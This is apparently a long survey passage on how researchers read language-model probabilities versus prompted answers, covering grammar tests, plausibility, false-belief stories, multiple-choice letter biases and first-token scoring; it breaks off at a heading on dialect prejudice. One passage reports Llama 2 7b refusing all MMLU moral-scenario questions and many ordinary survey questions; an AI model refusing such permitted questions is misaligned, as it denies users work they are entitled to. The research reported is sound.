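In a test of grammar, the targets can be two forms of the same word, so synonyms are rarely a problem. After "The keys to the cabinet", the next verb should be "are", and a researcher can check whether a model gives it a higher probability than "is". A model that relied on the nearest noun, "cabinet", would prefer "is" because that noun is singular. The researcher can also quote the same words in a prompt and ask, "What word is most likely to come next?" Hu and Levy (2023) compared these two methods in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* and found that they often give different results.

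To answer the question, the model must also interpret it, apply it to the quoted words and state the result. Hu and Levy call this a metalinguistic judgment, meaning a judgment about language. A model that made such judgments perfectly would give each word, "is" or "are", the same probability after both prompts. A base model also has the problem that "are" seldom comes right after a question mark in ordinary text.

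### Four tasks and four prompts

Hu and Levy used four tasks:

- In word prediction, the target is the true last word of a sentence, such as "wings" after "A butterfly is a flying insect with four large".
- In word comparison, the targets are a plausible and an implausible last word, such as "arrow" and "interview" after "The archer released the".
- In sentence judgment, the prompt shows either "Every child has studied" or "Every child have studied" and asks whether it is a good English sentence. The targets are "Yes" and "No".
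- In sentence comparison, the prompt shows both sentences with numbers and asks which is better. The targets are "1" and "2".

The direct method scores the last word after the unfinished sentence, or compares the probabilities of the two complete sentences, without using a question. The other three methods use prompts. For the butterfly sentence, one prompt is a question about what word is most likely to come next, followed by the unfinished sentence. Another puts the same request as an instruction to a "helpful writing assistant". The third contains the unfinished sentence in quotation marks, then a request for the best next word, and ends with "Answer:".

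The six models were three sizes of Flan-T5, which is instruction-tuned, and three models from OpenAI. Of the OpenAI models, text-curie-001 was essentially a base model, while text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 had further training. The direct method nearly always gave the best results. The few exceptions included the smallest Flan-T5, which predicted last words best after the instruction, and the davinci models, which did relatively well at word comparison when the question came last. Prompts that showed both sentences worked better than prompts that showed one, at least for models that did better than chance.

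Hu and Levy also checked whether the methods agreed on individual items. For word prediction, they correlated the log-probability of the last word under the direct method with its log-probability under each prompt. For the other tasks, they correlated the differences in log-probability between the two targets. The table shows the average correlations over the six models.

| Task | Question first | Instruction first | Question last |
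|---|---|---|---|
| Word prediction | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.63 |
| Word comparison | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| Sentence judgment | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Sentence comparison | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.22 |

Agreement falls as the task moves away from continuing a text. In the top two rows, it also depends on where the question is placed. When the question comes first, the prompt still ends with "four large", so "wings" is still a natural continuation, but when the question comes last, "wings" has to follow "Answer:". Putting the question last affected text-curie-001 most, lowering its correlation for word prediction from 0.95 to 0.43. In the two sentence tasks, the expected answer is always "Yes", "No" or a number, and the exact form of the prompt hardly mattered.

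Part of the decline may come from word frequency rather than from the prompts. A rare word has a low probability after almost any prompt, which raises the correlation for word prediction. Word frequency doesn't raise the correlation in the same way for the sentence tasks, because they compare the probabilities of sentences with those of unrelated words such as "Yes". The lower accuracy is therefore better evidence than this decline that the prompts fail to reveal some of what the models have learned.

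The direct method can also underestimate what a model has learned. In a small test with Chinese sentence pairs, text-davinci-003 scored about 0.6 with the direct method and 0.8 with the prompts. Hu and Levy suggest that the model, which OpenAI had optimized for English, may have needed more Chinese text in the prompt to score Chinese sentences well.

All six models are old, and only one was close to a base model. Researchers have since tested newer models on grammar, plausibility and reasoning about beliefs, and compared probabilities with prompted answers in 95 models.

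### The dispute over grammar

The choice of method has led linguists to opposite conclusions. In 2023, Dentella, Günther and Leivada asked three language models whether sentences were grammatical. They reported low accuracy, unstable answers and a bias toward "yes". In a 2024 reply, Hu, Levy and three co-authors arranged the same kind of material into minimal pairs like those in BLiMP and compared the probabilities of the two sentences in each pair instead of asking questions. The results agreed closely with human judgments.

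Asking a model about grammar tests more than its knowledge of grammar. A model could learn every rule of English and still fail to answer if its training text never contained the word "grammatical". But some linguists reject this distinction between what a model knows and what it answers. Katzir argues that a person who makes a grammatical mistake may do better with more time, whereas a language model's weights and prompt completely determine its next-word probabilities, so its failure shows a lack of competence. Hu and Levy reply that the probabilities a model assigns to sentences can contain information that the model cannot use when it answers a question about them.

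Leivada, Günther and Dentella objected to the 2024 reply on other grounds. They argued that giving models two sentences to compare is an easier test than judging one sentence by itself, which people can do. They also argued that if probability revealed grammaticality, a cutoff should separate grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. Chomsky had pointed out in 1957 that probability and grammaticality are different. "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" was extremely improbable when he invented it, but English speakers recognize it as grammatical.

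### Messages and errors

Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, accept that there is no cutoff and explain why minimal pairs work without one. In their theory, a writer starts with a message and either expresses it correctly or makes an error. The probability of a string s is then

P(s) = Σ P(s | m, g) × P(g | m) × P(m)

where the sum runs over every possible message m and both values of g, which is 1 if the writer followed the grammar and 0 if not. To simplify this, Hu and colleagues assume that each message has exactly one correct wording, and that errors are rare and about equally common for all messages. If the probability of an error is ε and there are K possible errors, then approximately

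P(correct string) = P(m)

P(string with one error) = (ε / K) × P(m)

Their example uses the eight strings that combine "The" or "A", "moon" or "moons", and "emerge" or "emerges". Only "The moon emerges", "A moon emerges" and "The moons emerge" are grammatical. People on Earth write about one moon far more often than about several, so the message about a single moon is much more probable.

Suppose (the numbers are invented) that the message behind "The moon emerges" has a probability of 0.001 and the one behind "The moons emerge" has 0.000001. An error has a probability of 0.02 and there are four possible errors, so each particular error has 0.005. The strings then have these probabilities:

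| String | Grammatical? | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| The moon emerges | Yes | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| The moon emerge | No | 0.005 × 0.001 | 0.000005 |
| The moons emerge | Yes | 0.000001 | 0.000001 |

GPT-2 gives "The moon emerge" a probability 200 times lower than "The moon emerges" but five times higher than "The moons emerge". It may still have learned how verbs agree with nouns, because sentences about more than one moon are rare, and that rarity can lower a sentence's probability more than a grammatical error does.

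The log odds of a grammatical string a and an ungrammatical string b separate the two influences:

log P(a) − log P(b) = [log P(message of a) − log P(message of b)] + log(K / ε)

If both strings express the same message, the part in brackets is zero and only log(K / ε) remains. This term is positive, so the grammatical string always has the higher probability. In the example, it is log 200, or about 5.3.

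If the strings express different messages, the part in brackets can be much larger than 5.3 in either direction. Suppose that, for two sentences picked at random, it follows a bell curve around zero with a standard deviation of 15. The grammatical sentence would then be more probable only 64% of the time, even though each error makes a string 200 times less probable. No cutoff could separate the two groups, and a perfect cutoff is impossible in any case, because a language has infinitely many grammatical sentences and their probabilities can't add up to more than one. Any ungrammatical string with a probability above zero must therefore be more probable than infinitely many long grammatical sentences.

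The moon example also shows that two strings can differ by one letter without being a good pair. "The moon emerge" is one letter away from "The moons emerge", but it is more likely to be a failed attempt at "The moon emerges". Defenders of a model can then easily excuse any wrong preference by attributing it to a difference in meaning. To prevent this, researchers need to check that the meanings match before they look at the probabilities.

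Hu and colleagues tested the theory on 280,000 sentence pairs in English and Chinese, with two base models for each language. As the theory predicts, the log-probabilities of the two sentences in a pair were correlated, and the correlation was generally weaker when their meanings were further apart. This is weak support because the sentences in a pair share most of their words, so even a model that only counted word frequencies would show a similar correlation.

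The larger the difference in log-probability within a pair, the larger the difference in how acceptable people found the two sentences. Participants had rated each sentence by itself, so this result partly addresses the complaint that only the models had pairs to compare. In English, the agreement was weaker when the two sentences matched less well in meaning, as predicted, but there was no clear sign of this in Chinese.

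Hu and colleagues also mixed grammatical and ungrammatical sentences and tried to separate them by probability. The highest AUC was 0.75, even with adjustments for sentence length and word frequency. Within pairs, the models gave the grammatical sentence a higher probability about 80% of the time. Both figures measure how often a grammatical sentence outscores an ungrammatical one, though on slightly different sets of sentences. Comparing sentences within pairs therefore had a modest advantage over using the best adjusted scores.

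### Grammaticality inside the model

A model might still distinguish grammatical from ungrammatical sentences internally, even if its probabilities also reflect other things. Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models*, looked for such a distinction in 25 pretrained models. They averaged a model's activations at the end of many grammatical sentences, did the same for ungrammatical ones, and took the difference between the averages as a direction. Their probe classifies each new sentence on its own, as people do, by which way its activations point along that direction.

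Li and Kim trained the probe on examples from linguistics papers and a textbook, then tested it on the 67 sets of sentences in BLiMP. The probe generally did better on larger models. It clearly beat chance on 94% of the sets for the best model, Qwen3-14B, but on only 13% for the smallest, Pythia-14m.

To find out whether the probe was detecting probability rather than grammar, Li and Kim trained it on grammatical sentences from the least probable fifth of their data and ungrammatical ones from the most probable fifth. A probe that relied on probability would have learned that improbable sentences are grammatical, and its accuracy on new sentences should have collapsed. The largest drop in any model was 3.19 percentage points, which is strong evidence that the models represent something about grammar that probability alone doesn't explain.

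Probes trained on grammar also worked on 11% of the data sets about other properties, such as plausibility and truth, compared with 56% of the grammar data sets. When Li and Kim removed the direction associated with those other properties, the probes detected grammar about as well as before.

Even so, successful probes in five of the strongest models classified only about two-thirds of English sentences correctly. Comparing the probabilities of minimal pairs was usually more accurate than classifying single sentences. When the probe also had a pair to compare, it scored between 13.4 points worse and 6.9 points better than the probabilities, and it tended to do better relative to them in larger models. Some grammatical rules were easier to detect with the probe in nearly all the models, and others with the probabilities. A poor result on a minimal-pair test therefore doesn't prove that a model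 has no internal record of the rule.

### Plausible and implausible events

The log odds formula also suggests a way to measure something other than grammar. If both sentences are grammatical, the penalty for errors disappears and the log odds depend on the messages they convey. "The nanny tutored the boy" and "The boy tutored the nanny" contain the same words, so a difference in probability should mostly reflect which event the model treats as more likely.

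*Log Probabilities Are a Reliable Estimate of Semantic Plausibility* (Kauf, Lenci and colleagues, 2024) used pairs like this to test the base and instruction-tuned versions of three 7-billion-parameter models, Mistral, Falcon and MPT. When the implausible sentence described something impossible, such as "The laptop bought the teacher", the models gave the plausible version a higher probability in 93% to 97% of pairs. They did nearly as well when only the last word changed, as in "The actor won the award" and "The actor won the battle". With pairs like the nanny and the boy, where both events are possible, accuracy was only 71% to 82%.

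Instruction tuning usually made little difference to the probabilities. The largest change was in Mistral, whose accuracy on the nanny-type pairs fell from 82% to 73%. Kauf and colleagues also asked the models about plausibility, using four different prompts. Falcon and MPT did no better than guessing with any of them, even though their probabilities showed they had learned a lot about which events are plausible. Mistral's results on the nanny-type pairs depended heavily on the prompt.

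| Method | Mistral base | Mistral instruction-tuned | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilities of the two sentences | 82% | 73% | 50% |
| Choose sentence 1 or 2 | 63% | 84% | 50% |
| Yes or no, with a definition of plausibility | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Rating from 1 to 7 | 46% | 61% | 50% |
| Yes or no, without a definition | 14% | 46% | 25% |

(In the last row, the model had to answer correctly for both sentences in a pair.)

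The tuned Mistral did better when it chose between numbered sentences than when Kauf and colleagues compared its probabilities, so a question prompt can work better for a particular tuned model. But it is hard to know which prompt to use, because the one that worked best for Mistral failed for Falcon and MPT, and small changes to it made Mistral fail too. Comparing probabilities gave similar results in all six models without any search for a good prompt.

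Probability is an imperfect measure of plausibility. People tend to write about unusual events and leave out what everyone knows, so the most ordinary event isn't always the one mentioned most often. Comparing sentences with the same words removes the effect of word frequency but not this bias.

### Task formats and small models

Any extra demands in a question should hurt weaker models most. Developmental psychologists have long faced a similar problem with children, who may know something but fail a test because they don't understand the question or can't remember all the information. Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, call these extra requirements task demands. Turning a sum into a story adds a task demand, whereas using larger numbers makes the sum harder without changing the ability being tested.

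Hu and Frank compared a harder format with an easier one on four abilities. For word prediction and grammar, they compared asking the model a question with reading its probabilities directly, much as Hu and Levy had done. For two kinds of reasoning, they compared having the model write an answer with having it choose from a fixed list. In one puzzle, a chair and a coat cost $13 together, and the chair costs $10 more than the coat. The coat costs $1.50, but the tempting answer is $3. In the harder format, the model has to write the answer. In the easier one, it passes if it gives the correct answer a higher mean log-probability per token than the tempting one.

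The demanding formats gave lower scores on all four abilities. The gap was widest in models with fewer parameters and less training. A question that a large model can handle may therefore make a small model seem to lack the ability altogether, which exaggerates the difference between the two models.

Guessing complicates the comparison for the puzzles. A model that can't solve them will still pick the right one of two answers about half the time, but it will almost never write the right answer by chance. It would show a large gap between the formats without any hidden ability. The grammar test doesn't have this problem, because guessing scores 50% whether the researcher compares the probabilities of the two sentences or asks the model to choose "1" or "2".

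### Where does David think the wine is?

Completion prompts can test not only single facts or rules but also whether a model keeps track of what a character in a story believes. Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026) used them this way in *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*. In one story, David puts some wine in the garage and goes out. While he is away, Marta moves it to the fridge. The story ends with "David thinks the wine is in the", and the targets are "garage" and "fridge". In another version, David is there when Marta moves the wine, so the answer changes from "garage" to "fridge".

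For each story, Trott and colleagues calculated the log odds of the original location over the new one, which should be positive if David missed the move and negative if he saw it. They wrote 16 versions of each of 12 stories, 192 in all. They varied which location came first in the text and which came last, and mentioned each exactly twice. This makes it harder for a model to succeed by repeating the most recent or most frequent location.

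Trott and colleagues tested 41 base and instruction-tuned models with downloadable weights. In 14 of them, the log odds changed significantly with what David knew, always in the right direction. Across all the models, the log odds were on average 1.5 lower when David saw the move, which makes the odds of "garage" over "fridge" about 4.5 times lower. But a model strongly biased toward "fridge" could show this change and still give "fridge" the higher probability in both versions. The correct location had the higher probability 56.4% of the time on average, not far above chance. The best score was 74.5%, reached by versions of OLMo 2 13B, including the base model. People completing the same stories scored about 82.7%.

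The verb also affected the log odds. Both people and models were more likely to favor the original location after "David thinks the wine is in the" than after a sentence about where David looks for it. This happened whether or not David had seen the move. Saying that someone "thinks" something often suggests that they are wrong, and models could learn this from ordinary text. The verb's effect in people was near the middle of the range for the 41 models, but the effect of what David knew was larger in people than in any of the models.

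Completing an unfinished story might be an unfair test for instruction-tuned models, so Trott and colleagues also asked 21 of them questions about the stories. They gave each model the story in its own chat format and asked, "Where does David think the wine is?" They then started the assistant's reply with "David thinks the wine is in the" and measured the same two probabilities as before.

Average accuracy was 62% with the questions and 59.4% with the plain stories, a small but statistically significant difference. The best models did not improve, and the highest score still came from a plain story. Unlike Hu and Levy's prompts, the questions did not lower accuracy on average, probably because the target was still the natural next word. If a model had had to start the reply itself, it could have begun with "David" or "The", leaving little probability for either "garage" or "fridge".

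## Ranking statements and choosing letters across 95 models

Researchers who test a model's knowledge with multiple-choice questions also have to decide whether to read its probabilities or ask it for an answer. *Likelihood Ranking doesn't Scale Like Prompting in LLMs* (Bondielli, Passaro and colleagues, 2026) compared the two methods on 95 base and instruction-tuned models with 0.1 billion to 104 billion parameters. It used 88,910 questions, with an average of 5.35 options each, from ten public datasets on subjects such as school science, health and common sense.

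For statement ranking, another language model, gpt-oss-20b, turned every option into a sentence. A question about what Earth's core mainly consists of, with the options basalt, iron, magma and quartz, would become four statements such as "Earth's core is primarily composed of iron." The tested model received one statement at a time, without the question or the other statements. The program then chose the statement with the lowest perplexity:

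perplexity = exp(−total log-probability / number of tokens)

The lowest perplexity belongs to the statement with the highest mean log-probability per token, so this is a length-normalized score.

For prompted answering, the same model received the question with its lettered options and an instruction to give only the letter. Tuned models got a direct question, in their chat template if they had one, while base models got an unfinished sentence about which letter was correct. The program searched the first 15 tokens of the reply for an option's letter or text. If it found more than one answer, it marked the reply wrong.

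Statement ranking improved slowly with model size and leveled off well below the best prompted scores, following nearly the same curve in base and tuned models. In small models, prompted answering often scored much lower than statement ranking, but it improved steeply with size and eventually scored much higher. Prompting overtook statement ranking at a considerably smaller size in tuned models than in base models. The pattern was similar on all ten datasets, though the size at which this happened varied. On the SciQ science questions, where statement ranking already scored between 65% and 85%, prompting needed larger models to overtake it than on OpenBookQA.

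The flat curve seems to come more from leaving the options out of the prompt than from reading probabilities instead of written answers. In a control with 51 of the models, Bondielli and colleagues put the question and all the options in the prompt, then scored each option by its perplexity as a continuation. Accuracy rose with model size much as it did for prompted answers, and a test found no significant difference between the two slopes (p = 0.58). With 51 models, that is only weak evidence that the slopes are equal, and the correlation between the two scores was moderate (0.54). But the control's results were still much closer to those from prompting than to those from statement ranking.

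### Why the two curves separate

Bondielli and colleagues explain the gap by distinguishing a model's preferences among statements from its ability to use them to answer. They argue that pretraining produces weak preferences that improve slowly, and that instruction tuning mainly teaches the model to turn those preferences into an answer.

There is good evidence that choosing from a list is a separate skill, but base models can acquire it without instruction tuning. *OLMES* tests 15 base models in two ways, by having them choose a lettered answer and by ranking the answer texts after the bare question. On ARC-Challenge, the eight weakest models were near chance with letters but above chance with texts. Llama-3-70B, the strongest, scored 93.7% with letters and only 69.0% with texts. OLMo-7B-0424 went through the same change during training. On MMLU, it chose letters at random until it had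 read about 400 billion tokens, although its ranking of answer texts had shown some knowledge well before that. *OLMoE* (2024) reports that another base model's accuracy with letters began to rise at around a trillion tokens. Instruction tuning may make the skill appear in smaller models.

Bondielli and colleagues used other language models as judges to check the wording of the statements for a sample of 900 questions. The statements kept the meaning of the original answer in 99% of cases, and all the statements for a question shared one sentence pattern in 95%. The wording could still be lowering the ranking's accuracy through surface form competition, because a well-made sentence can contain a rare phrase. Averaging over tokens may also have reduced accuracy somewhat, as it did on BEAR.

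Wording is unlikely to be the main cause, though. The 69.0% for Llama-3-70B already includes a correction for wording, which subtracts each answer's score after a neutral prompt, and a gap of almost 25 points remained. *OLMES* also compares four ways of correcting the scores. On ARC-Challenge, picking the best one for each model would have added only 0.2 points on average.

A stronger rival explanation is that comparing visible options is an easier task. With the list in the prompt, a model can compare iron with quartz, whereas the statement about iron is scored without reference to quartz. Questions with the option "none of the above" don't make sense without the list. Bondielli and colleagues accept that prompted answering resembles an easier task, and their control supports this. The program in the control could pick only a listed option, so following the format instruction could not improve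 a model's accuracy, yet accuracy still rose steeply.

*The Shape of Wisdom* (2026) measures how much a list of options helps models on questions they had answered wrongly in their own words. A model passed a question if it picked the right option in at least three of four orderings. Llama-3.1-8B passed on 60% of these questions, Qwen2.5-7B on 54% and Gemma-2-9B on 52%, but Llama-3.2-1B on only 6%. With four options, random picking would pass about 5% of the time, so the smallest model may have gained nothing from the list. For the questions a model passed, its activations already gave the right answer a median rank of first or second among the candidates, compared with fourth to eighth for the rest.

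Part of that gain comes from the list leaving out the model's own wrong answer. Statement ranking has the same advantage because it also considers only the listed answers, so these percentages overstate how much comparison adds. Still, they suggest that the larger models often had some support for the right answer before it was listed, which fits both explanations.

Bondielli and colleagues also found that the average difference in perplexity between a model's first and second choice was close to zero for most models, apart from some with 4 to 10 billion parameters. They take this as a sign that the preferences are diffuse. But perplexity spreads the effect of one word over the whole statement, so a clear preference for that word can produce only a small difference. If two 20-token statements differ only in the last word, and the model gives "iron" twice the probability of "magma", a perplexity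 of 8.00 for the first statement means 8.28 for the second. Small margins are still a practical problem, because if the statements also differed in another word, and that word were half as probable in the "iron" statement as its counterpart in the other, the preference for "iron" would be cancelled.

The choice of method can decide whether two base models look different. *OLMES* collects published scores for ARC-Challenge. On a leaderboard that ranked answer texts, Llama-2-13B had 59.4% and Llama-3-8B had 60.2%, but when the models chose letters, the scores were 67.6% and 78.6%. *OLMES* tests each model both ways and keeps the better score, and *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) follows this standard for the OLMo 2 base models. This is fair to weak and strong models alike, but a table of such scores mixes two tasks. In the *OLMES* results for ARC-Challenge, Llama-2-7B has 54.2% from ranking texts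 and Llama-2-13B has 67.3% from choosing letters, so some of the difference may be skill at choosing letters.

### From an option to its letter

To give a lettered answer, a model has to choose an option, connect it to its letter and then predict that letter. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) treats the choice and the connection, which it calls binding, as two stages of the computation. The model has to work out the connection from the prompt each time because the weights can't store it, since "iron" may be B in one question and D in the next.

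*Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023) traces part of this process in Chinchilla, a large DeepMind model. At the last position of the prompt, a few attention heads (separate parts of the attention mechanism) attend to the label of the correct option and raise the probability of that letter. These heads appear to use both the option's place in the list and the letter itself. *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (2024) notes that the behavior doesn't fully carry over to labels other than A, B, C and D.

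So the log-probability of "B" depends on more than what the model has learned about Earth's core. A model can give iron a higher probability than the other answers and still fail to connect it to B, or it can give B a high probability regardless of which answer it labels.

### Preferences for letters and positions

Zheng, Zhou and colleagues tested 20 models for such preferences by moving the right answer (*Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, 2023). They ran MMLU with the options in their original order, then four more times with every right answer at A, then B, then C, then D. A model that considered only the content would score the same each time. The table shows accuracy in percent.

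| Model | Type | Original order | All at A | All at B | All at C | All at D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-30B | Base | 53.1 | 68.2 | 54.1 | 50.1 | 41.2 |
| Llama-2-70B | Base | 64.0 | 61.5 | 68.6 | 64.1 | 62.0 |
| Falcon-40B | Base | 51.8 | 46.3 | 45.2 | 64.8 | 47.9 |
| Falcon-40B | Instruction-tuned | 51.5 | 38.3 | 38.9 | 55.7 | 69.1 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | Instruction-tuned | 67.2 | 65.3 | 68.5 | 74.2 | 60.9 |

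Llama-30B scored 14 points below GPT-3.5-turbo in the original order but above it when every right answer was A. Tuning didn't remove Falcon's bias. The base model did best when the right answer was C and the tuned model when it was D, although their ordinary scores were almost identical.

A model that prefers A may be favoring the letter or the first position. To separate the two, Zheng and colleagues shuffled the labels, so that a list might run B, D, A, C, and in a separate test removed them. They calculated the model's accuracy for each letter that the right answer could have, and used the standard deviation of those accuracies to measure bias. For GPT-3.5-turbo on MMLU, it was 5.5 with ordinary labels, 5.1 with shuffled labels and 1.0 without labels. The letters therefore caused most of this model's bias. Other models, including Llama-30B and Falcon-40B, still had a pronounced preference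 without the labels, which suggests that they favored certain positions.

The test without labels is harder to interpret for the downloadable models because it changes the scoring method as well as the prompt. The program has to score the answer texts instead of the letters. Accuracy was usually lower without labels.

The source of the preferences is unclear. Models of different sizes trained on the same text preferred different letters, so how often each letter appears as an answer in that text does not seem to explain the preferences on its own. Including five worked examples in the prompt generally reduced the bias but could also change which letters it favored. Llama-30B was biased against C without examples and toward C with them.

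The most direct correction is to rotate the options until each has appeared under every letter, then average the probabilities for each option. With four options this takes four runs per question. Zheng and colleagues propose a cheaper method, PriDe, which assumes that the observed probability of a letter is a product:

P(letter) ∝ P(preference for that letter) × P(option beside it)

Rotating the options on about 5% of the questions gives an estimate of the model's preference for each letter. Each option appears once under each letter, so the options contribute equally to each letter's average log-probability, and any remaining difference between the letters is the model's preference. On the remaining questions, the program divides each letter's probability by the estimated preference for that letter. Suppose a model gives A 0.40 and D 0.30 on a question, and its general preferences are 0.35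 for A and 0.15 for D. Dividing gives 1.14 for A and 2.00 for D, so the corrected answer is D. The method relies on the preference being similar across questions.

A space at the end of the prompt can also interfere with measuring which letter a model chooses. Bondielli and colleagues left no space after the final colon because, in early trials, adding one often made several base models produce the end-of-text token instead of a letter. Tuned models did not have this problem. *Mind the Gap* (2025) measures the effect in 15 base and tuned models by comparing the letter's token with and without its leading space after "Answer:". Accuracy on MMLU was higher in every model when the space was part of the letter's token, usually by less than 2.5 points. The largest gain on any dataset was about 11%, for Qwen 2.5 72B on HellaSwag. Even small differences could change a ranking. On MMLU, Llama 3.1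 70B Instruct led Qwen 2.5 72B by 82.3% to 81.9% with the space in the prompt, but trailed it by 82.6% to 83.2% with the space in the token.

### Tuned models that begin with "Sure"

Reading the first token of a reply assumes that the model gives its answer there. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *My Answer is C*, tested this assumption on six instruction-tuned models. They compared the most probable letter at the start of the reply with the option the model chose in its full written answer. They trained a separate model to identify the choice in the written text. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Look at the Text*, repeated the comparison on some of these models and on Gemma-7b. In both studies, the models were told to answer MMLU questions with a single letter.

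| Instruction-tuned model | Letter and written answer differ | Accuracy, first token | Accuracy, written answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x7b | 9.0% | 65.9% | 66.3% |
| Mistral 7b v0.2 | 10.2% | 53.2% | 53.6% |
| Mistral 7b v0.1 | 15.1% | 51.2% | 52.0% |
| Llama 2 70b | 13.2% | 53.9% | 55.6% |
| Llama 2 13b | 35.3% | 40.2% | 47.6% |
| Llama 2 7b | 51.4% | 34.9% | 41.0% |
| Gemma 7b | 56.8% | 30.2% | 50.8% |

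(For Llama 2 7b, *Look at the Text* gives 43.1% for the written answers.)

Many of the mismatches occur because of how the reply begins. A model that is about to write "Sure! The answer is (C)" puts little probability on any letter at the first position, and the ranking of the letters there need not match the answer that follows. Gemma usually began by repeating "Answer:", and the Llama 2 models began with a space token, so Wang and colleagues also measured the letter probabilities at the third token for Gemma and the second for Llama 2. The letter choices were then slightly more stable when the question changed, but still less stable than the written answers.

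Refusals are the other main cause. On 414 survey questions about public issues, the mismatch for Llama 2 7b reached 66.2%, and the model refused to answer as many as 51.4% of the questions. The letters still had probabilities when it refused, so the first-token method recorded an opinion that the model would not have expressed. Llama 2 7b also refused all 895 questions in the "moral scenarios" section of MMLU, which asks whether described actions are morally wrong. Because it never chose a letter there, its written answers were scored as having no letter bias.

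Stricter instructions reduced the mismatch on the survey questions in five of the six models but didn't eliminate it. Adding an example of the desired format could increase the mismatch. When the prompt contained a dummy question with "Answer: C", the first-token method chose C about 85% of the time for Llama 2 70b, compared with 32% under a strict instruction without the example. The written answers were spread more evenly.

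Written answers also changed less than first-token answers when the researchers reordered the options or added typing errors, except in Mistral, where the two were about equally steady. In Gemma and Llama 2 7b, the written answers had less letter bias than the first-token answers even after the PriDe correction. Refusals explain some of the steadiness in Llama 2, because repeated refusals of the same question count as consistent answers. Refusals can't explain Gemma's results on MMLU, since it rarely gave an answer outside the options.

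Later tuned models have the same problem. *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (Cappelletti, Poppi and colleagues, 2025) reports how often the most probable first token was a valid letter on MMLU. The rate was 85.9% for Qwen-2-7B, but only 27.6% for Mistral-Nemo-12B, 10.7% for Phi-4-14B and 9.5% for Llama-3.1-8B. Even a valid letter could be misleading, since "A" may begin the sentence "A possible answer could be C".

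The remedy in that study was to start the model's reply with "Given the question and the possible options, my answer is:" and read the next token. The share of valid letters rose to 99.3% in Llama-3.1-8B, but only to 41.2% in Phi-4. Accuracy, judged by the most probable permitted letter, improved far more in some models than in others. Llama-3.1-8B improved from 63.1% to 68.4%, so its ranking of the letters was mostly intact without the added opening, even though a letter was rarely the top token. In Gemma-2-9B, accuracy rose from 33.9% to 72.1%, so reading the next token without the opening would have made a capable model look close to guessing. Adding "Please answer only with" and the list of options to the question improved results less reliably.

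The opening words of the reply matter in even newer models. On Guo and colleagues' forecasting prompt, the median candidate mass was below one half in all nine tuned models tested, including four Qwen3 models. When the reply was started for them, it was above one half in all nine. The prompt contains an unusual trap, a second question, so these results don't show how often ordinary multiple-choice tests go wrong. But low candidate mass isn't limited to that prompt. The much larger Qwen2.5-72B also put little mass on "True" and "False" when judging its own answers, with a median of about one in a million on MMLU.

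A high candidate mass does not guarantee a valid measurement either. When Guo and colleagues put a space before each of the five permitted numbers in a rating prompt, the mass in Qwen3-4B rose from about 0.00001 to 0.994. But all five numbers now began with the same space token, so the first token no longer distinguished them. They therefore recommend repeating any checks on the targets after changing the prompt.

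### Filling in the blank

Early in training, base models can't yet use a list of options, so their lettered scores move up and down almost at random. This makes it hard for developers to tell whether a change to the training data has helped. *Toward Stable and Consistent Evaluation Results* (Luan, Tian and colleagues, 2025) proposes a fill-in-the-blank score instead. This method leaves the options out of the prompt, joins each one to the question in turn and takes the combination with the lowest perplexity as the model's answer. It is close to the ranking of answer texts in *OLMES*, but differs from statement ranking because it keeps the question.

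Luan and colleagues tested the method on 96 saved copies of their own base models, which have 1 billion and 2 billion parameters. They assumed that scores should rise with training and measured stability with Kendall's rank correlation. Across all pairs of copies, this is the share in which the later copy scored higher minus the share in which it scored lower. A value of 1 means the later copy always scored higher, and 0 means it scored higher and lower equally often.

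| Questions | 1 billion: options in prompt | 1 billion: fill in the blank | 2 billion: options in prompt | 2 billion: fill in the blank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.637 | 0.845 | 0.795 | 0.834 |
| CMMLU (Chinese exam questions) | 0.754 | 0.895 | 0.941 | 0.893 |
| MMLU-Pro (harder, more options) | 0.382 | 0.778 | 0.603 | 0.874 |

The improvement was largest where the original method was least stable. For the smaller model on MMLU-Pro, the later copy scored higher in about 69% of pairs with the original method (0.382) and 89% with the new one (0.778), ignoring ties. The only decline was for the larger model on CMMLU, where the original scores already rose steadily.

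A steady rise makes a score more useful for comparing copies of one model, but it doesn't show that the score measures knowledge. Perplexity falls throughout training as a model gets better at predicting text of any kind, and some of that improvement could help right answers score higher than wrong ones for reasons unrelated to the test's subject.

Luan and colleagues also wanted base-model scores that would predict which models become the best after tuning. The large improvement they report comes from a different part of their method, a prompt that gives worked examples before problems where the model writes out a solution. On six such tests, mostly in mathematics, this prompt raised the average rank correlation between six Llama base models and their tuned versions from 0.41 to 0.78. For 16 of their own models, the correlation rose from 0.07 to 0.26. They give no such figure for the fill-in-the-blank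 score, so it is unknown how much that score helps when comparing base models with tuned ones.

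## Stereotypes read from adjectives that follow a dialect

Researchers also use probabilities to study associations that have no right answer. *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) tests whether language models link negative traits to people who write in African American English (AAE), a dialect associated with the descendants of enslaved African Americans. The prompts never mention race. The method, matched guise probing, adapts a sociolinguistics experiment in which people hear recordings in two dialects and judge the speakers.

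The main texts are 2,019 tweets in AAE, each with a translation into Standard American English (SAE). One tweet begins "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream", and its translation begins "I am so happy". The program places each version in a completion prompt such as 'A person who says "…" tends to be' and looks up the probability of each trait adjective as the next token. A second set contains 2,000 unrelated tweets, half in each dialect.

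The study's preprint, *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (2024), lists nine prompts and 37 adjectives, including "brilliant", "loyal", "lazy" and "rude". The adjectives come from a series of surveys, begun in 1933, of Americans' racial stereotypes. Hofmann and colleagues kept only those that are single tokens in every model they tested. The main comparison covers the base model GPT-2, the masked model RoBERTa, the gap-filling model T5, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which OpenAI had trained further on human feedback (people's judgments of which replies are better).

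### The average log ratio

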